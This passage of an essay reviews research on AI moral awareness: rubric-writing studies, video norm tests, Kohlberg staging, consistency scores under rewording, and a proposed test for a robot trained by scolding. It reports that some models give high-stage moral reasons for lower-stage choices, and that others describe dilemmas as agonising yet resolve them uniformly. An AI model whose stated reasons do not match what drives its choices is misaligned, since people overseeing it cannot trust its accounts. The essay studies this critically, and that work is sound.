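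Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's own instructions allowed. When these were rewritten in more general terms, the average score for free answers rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the models whose scores rose. The models' rubrics also contained many points that the philosophers had left out, but more than half of these concerned how to frame the problem or acknowledge uncertainty. On consequences, the models and the philosophers each included about the same number of points that the other had left out.

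The two studies are compatible. Models of 2026 can apparently say what matters in a clearly presented dilemma, while models from a year or more earlier often had trouble finding it in a messy one. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write good rubrics and still fail when it has to discern for itself what matters. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* makes a stronger claim, that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. That could be true for written cases but not for a robot that has to construct the case from what its cameras show.

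*EgoNormia* (2025) tests models in a situation closer to a robot's. The model watches video from the viewpoint of someone taking part in a scene, then chooses an appropriate action and a justification for it. The best models of the time did worse than people, mainly because they missed a norm or prioritised the wrong one. Retrieving similar examples for the models to consult improved their answers. The videos had no sound, so the models could not use anything people said, such as a child saying that a cake was for later.

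Multiple-choice questions also make it easier for a model to notice a norm it has missed, since one of the options may mention it. The dental students in tests of moral sensitivity got no such prompt. *NormAct* (2026) goes further by testing whether embodied agents follow unspoken norms without being prompted.

Models specialised for robots may still be poor at some social judgements. *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, October 2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER on real interactions between people and robots. It was better than GPT-4o-mini, an older general-purpose model, at judging errors and competence, but worse at detailed social judgements. Weiner and Korpan suggest that visible cues may be easier for it than a person's inner state. For example, a dropped plate is visible, but a child's hope of eating the cake tomorrow has to be inferred.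 However, the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so their results may differ for other reasons.

All these tests concern moral awareness in the sense of noticing morally relevant information. If they included enough irrelevant detail and didn't prompt the robot, they could establish that it has this awareness, because noticing means picking out the relevant information. They can't show whether the robot would act on what it noticed.

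### Whether the reasons guide the choice

One way to tell moral understanding from trained behaviour is to compare a model's stated reasons with its choices. Kasat, Singh and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026) with 13 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model responded to six classic dilemmas under three kinds of prompt, producing more than 600 responses. Other language models then assigned each response to one of Kohlberg's stages of moral development.

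The two highest stages, at which people appeal to a social contract or universal principles, accounted for 86% of the responses. Kasat and colleagues put the usual figure for people at about 20%, with around half at the fourth stage, law and order. The kind of prompt made no significant difference, and even the smallest model averaged above stage 5. Most models gave reasons that broadly matched their choices, but several, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to give high-stage reasons for lower-stage choices. Kasat and colleagues call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has given the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it.

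Reaching Kohlberg's high stages is, on its own, weak evidence of moral understanding. Companies train models to talk about rights and harm, and answers that use this vocabulary score at the top stages, so a model would score highly whether or not it understood what it was saying. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. They also find it suspicious that models stayed at the same stage across dilemmas, but a person with settled principles might do so too, and two arguments at the same stage can be quite different.

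The mismatch between reasons and choices is better evidence, but Kohlberg's stages apply to reasons, not choices, so deciding that a choice belongs to a lower stage than its justification takes some interpretation. Kasat and colleagues propose a sharper test, with pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the right action.

Another approach ignores the reasons and looks for a pattern in the choices. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, argue that before asking whether a system has the right values, testers should check that it follows any consistent policy at all. Their paper, from September 2026, sets four conditions:

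- stability (S): rewording a situation doesn't change the choice
- monotonicity (M): as the stakes rise, the choice may switch but doesn't go back and forth
- decisiveness (D): the system makes the same choice nearly every time it faces the same situation
- Pareto viability (P): if everyone affected prefers one option and the authorities permit it, the system chooses that option

The overall score is

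C = (S × M × D × P)^(1/4)

where P is twice the share of correct choices in these clear cases, minus 1, and a negative P counts as 0. A score of 0 on any condition makes the total 0.

Libert and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitored an industrial site with a developing chemical leak and could either intervene at once or wait for legal review. Each job had five wordings and five levels of stakes, and each model completed 3,500 trials per job.

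At one level of stakes, rewording alone changed how often one model chose an action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. Success in one job also didn't predict success in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak but 0.21 as an assistant answering questions about a financial company's use of data. Average scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.75.

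These models were newer than most of those Kasat and colleagues tested, and stronger ones have come out since. Libert and colleagues also did not test people, whose moral judgements can change with wording too. Still, a 99-point swing makes it hard to believe that the morally relevant features, which stayed the same, guided the choice. It also complicates Zhu and Lazar's result, because a model may be able to list the right considerations but still act on the wording.

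The four conditions can detect a cake robot that ignores what people want, but not one that follows permission without moral understanding. Suppose the robot relies on one stored estimate and leaves the plate every time. Its stability, monotonicity and decisiveness are perfect, but in half of the clear cases the child and the caregiver both want the stale cake gone. It gets only 50% of the clear cases right, so P is 0 and its total is 0. A second robot clears the plate only if someone has given it permission. It scores 1, although it knows nothing about what the cake means to the child. Libert and colleagues would accept this, since they present coherence as a minimum and not as a sign of good values.

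Decisiveness may not always be a virtue. According to a media release from Harvard's Ash Center, researchers found that models described tragic trade-offs as difficult but then resolved them almost uniformly, whereas truly undecided people in earlier research had chosen roughly at random. The researchers call the models' response "crocodile tears". The same uniformity would count in the models' favour by the standard of Libert and colleagues. Both judgements could be right, because a predictable policy is useful even when the talk of difficulty has no bearing on the choice. But uniformity doesn't prove the talk empty, since a judge can find a case agonising and still decide every such case the same way.

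Tests like these can provide evidence about whether a model acts for moral reasons if testers change one consideration at a time and check whether the model's choice changes with it. Evidence against is easier to get than evidence for. If the choice changes with the wording, the model is not acting on the reason it gives. But a model whose choice changes with the child's interest might be responding to something that usually accompanies that interest, such as the child's presence at the table.

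### What observers believe about a robot

The remaining sense of moral awareness is feeling concern for others, and people who have met a robot can report whether it seems to feel this. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to a robot that seems aware of human values. Seventeen students and researchers each sat between two Furhat robots, which are humanoid heads with projected faces. Each participant chose one of two keywords for a set of pictures, heard the robots' choices and could then change their answer. The robots also took turns describing pictures. One connected its pictures with human life, for instance by saying how wonderful it is to have someone who takes care of you, while the other remarked on things like the pastel colours.

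At the end, 82.4% of the participants correctly identified the "value-aware" robot. They rated it as more loyal than the other robot but equally caring. Participants gave way in about 23% of cases when both robots disagreed with them, 2.8% when only the value-aware robot did, and 1.0% when only the other robot did. The difference between the last two figures could easily be chance, so participants did not rely more on the value-aware robot even though most of them recognised it.

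The study was designed to measure people's impressions of the robots. The researchers wrote all of the robots' lines in advance, and neither robot understood the pictures or valued anything in them. The experiment is a useful warning because a few well-chosen sentences were enough for most people to tell the robots apart in the way the researchers wanted.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the tendency to see a mind behind fluent language to seeing faces in clouds. People normally hear fluent, responsive language only from beings with minds, so such language suggests a mind even when there is little other evidence for one. By contrast, participants in the experiments of *A moral Turing test* agreed less with justifications for moral choices that they thought came from AI, whatever the true source.

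Freire and colleagues also separate two things people attribute to minds, agency (such as planning and self-control) and experience (such as pain and pleasure). Evidence of agency isn't automatically evidence of experience. The tests of noticing and coherence are about agency. They can't detect feeling, because a designer could build a machine that gives every response they measure but feels nothing. Testing for feeling would require an accepted theory of which physical or computational processes produce it, and Sharkey and the Blums disagree about that.

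### A test for a robot that learned from scoldings

Nobody designed these tests for a robot that has learned from reward and punishment, but their methods suggest a way to test one. The test would need to include harmful acts for which the robot was never punished, harmless acts for which it was, and situations in which nobody is present to reward or punish it.

Suppose the caregiver has scolded the robot equally often for throwing away cake someone had saved and for putting mugs on the wrong shelf. The child is drying orange peel on the windowsill for a school experiment, and has said so in front of the robot. The peel looks like rubbish, and the robot has never been scolded over anything like it. Engineers now switch off the robot's learning so that it can't learn anything from the test. The caregiver says that mugs can go on any shelf from now on, then goes out.

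The robot then gets four jobs, each with the same reward for finishing quickly. The jobs are to clear away saved cake, put mugs on the nearest shelf (which used to be the wrong one), throw out the peel, and throw out some other peel that the child has finished with. The table gives invented figures for how often three kinds of robot would hold back.

| Job | Relies on stored estimates | Forecasts scoldings | Responds to harm |
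|---|---|---|---|
| Saved cake (punished, harmful) | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Mugs (punished, harmless) | 95% | 5% | 15% |
| Peel the child needs (new, harmful) | 5% | 5% | 85% |
| Peel nobody needs (new, harmless) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

On the cake alone, the first and third robots look the same. Two averages separate them:

effect of harm = average rate for the harmful jobs − average rate for the harmless jobs

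effect of past punishment = average rate for the punished jobs − average rate for the new jobs

For the robot with stored estimates, harm has no effect and past punishment makes a difference of 90 points. For the robot that responds to harm, harm makes a difference of 80 points and past punishment 10. Neither affects the robot that forecasts scoldings, because it expects no scolding while the caregiver is out. Repeating the test with the caregiver at home would identify that robot, because it would start leaving the cake alone again.

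Without the announcement, a considerate robot might keep to a harmless house rule about mugs simply because the caregiver cares about it, and an observer would mistake this for a fear of scolding. The announcement also makes the test resemble Smetana's study, which asked preschool children which acts would still be wrong if there were no rule. In a harder version, the caregiver would permit the robot to throw out the peel while the child still needed it.

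Testing a robot on one new harm is not enough. If it held back from all 20 new harms in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The harms should also vary in appearance and wording, as in the work of Libert and colleagues, and some should be odd enough that no training text is likely to describe them. The robot must never have been penalised for any of these harms, unlike the best learner in the trolley worlds of Rosen and colleagues, which was penalised for every violation.

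If the robot runs on a language model, engineers should give it the same test before the first scolding. If it already spares the peel 85% of the time, it learned this from text, and the scoldings added nothing. They should also ask the robot whose peel it was, but only after the test, because asking beforehand would draw its attention to the peel and spoil the result. A robot that threw the peel away but answers correctly noticed the child's interest and did not act on it. If it can't answer, its only failure may have been not noticing.

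The engineers could also change only the robot's internal record that the child needs the peel. If the gripper then went ahead, that would show that the record guides the action and isn't just used to explain it. This test is straightforward in a robot that stores its information in separate, labelled places, but in a large neural network it may be hard to find the right record or to change it without changing something else.

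A robot that passed would give fairly strong evidence that it can notice a consideration about someone else and respond to it without expecting punishment. That might satisfy Rowlands's account of acting for a reason. Hills would also want the robot to explain why the peel matters and to follow someone else's explanation. Hills's standard would therefore require a conversation too. The test would not show whether the robot felt anything. A robot whose designer had given enough weight to the child's well-being would also spare the peel, and so would one of Véliz's moral zombies.
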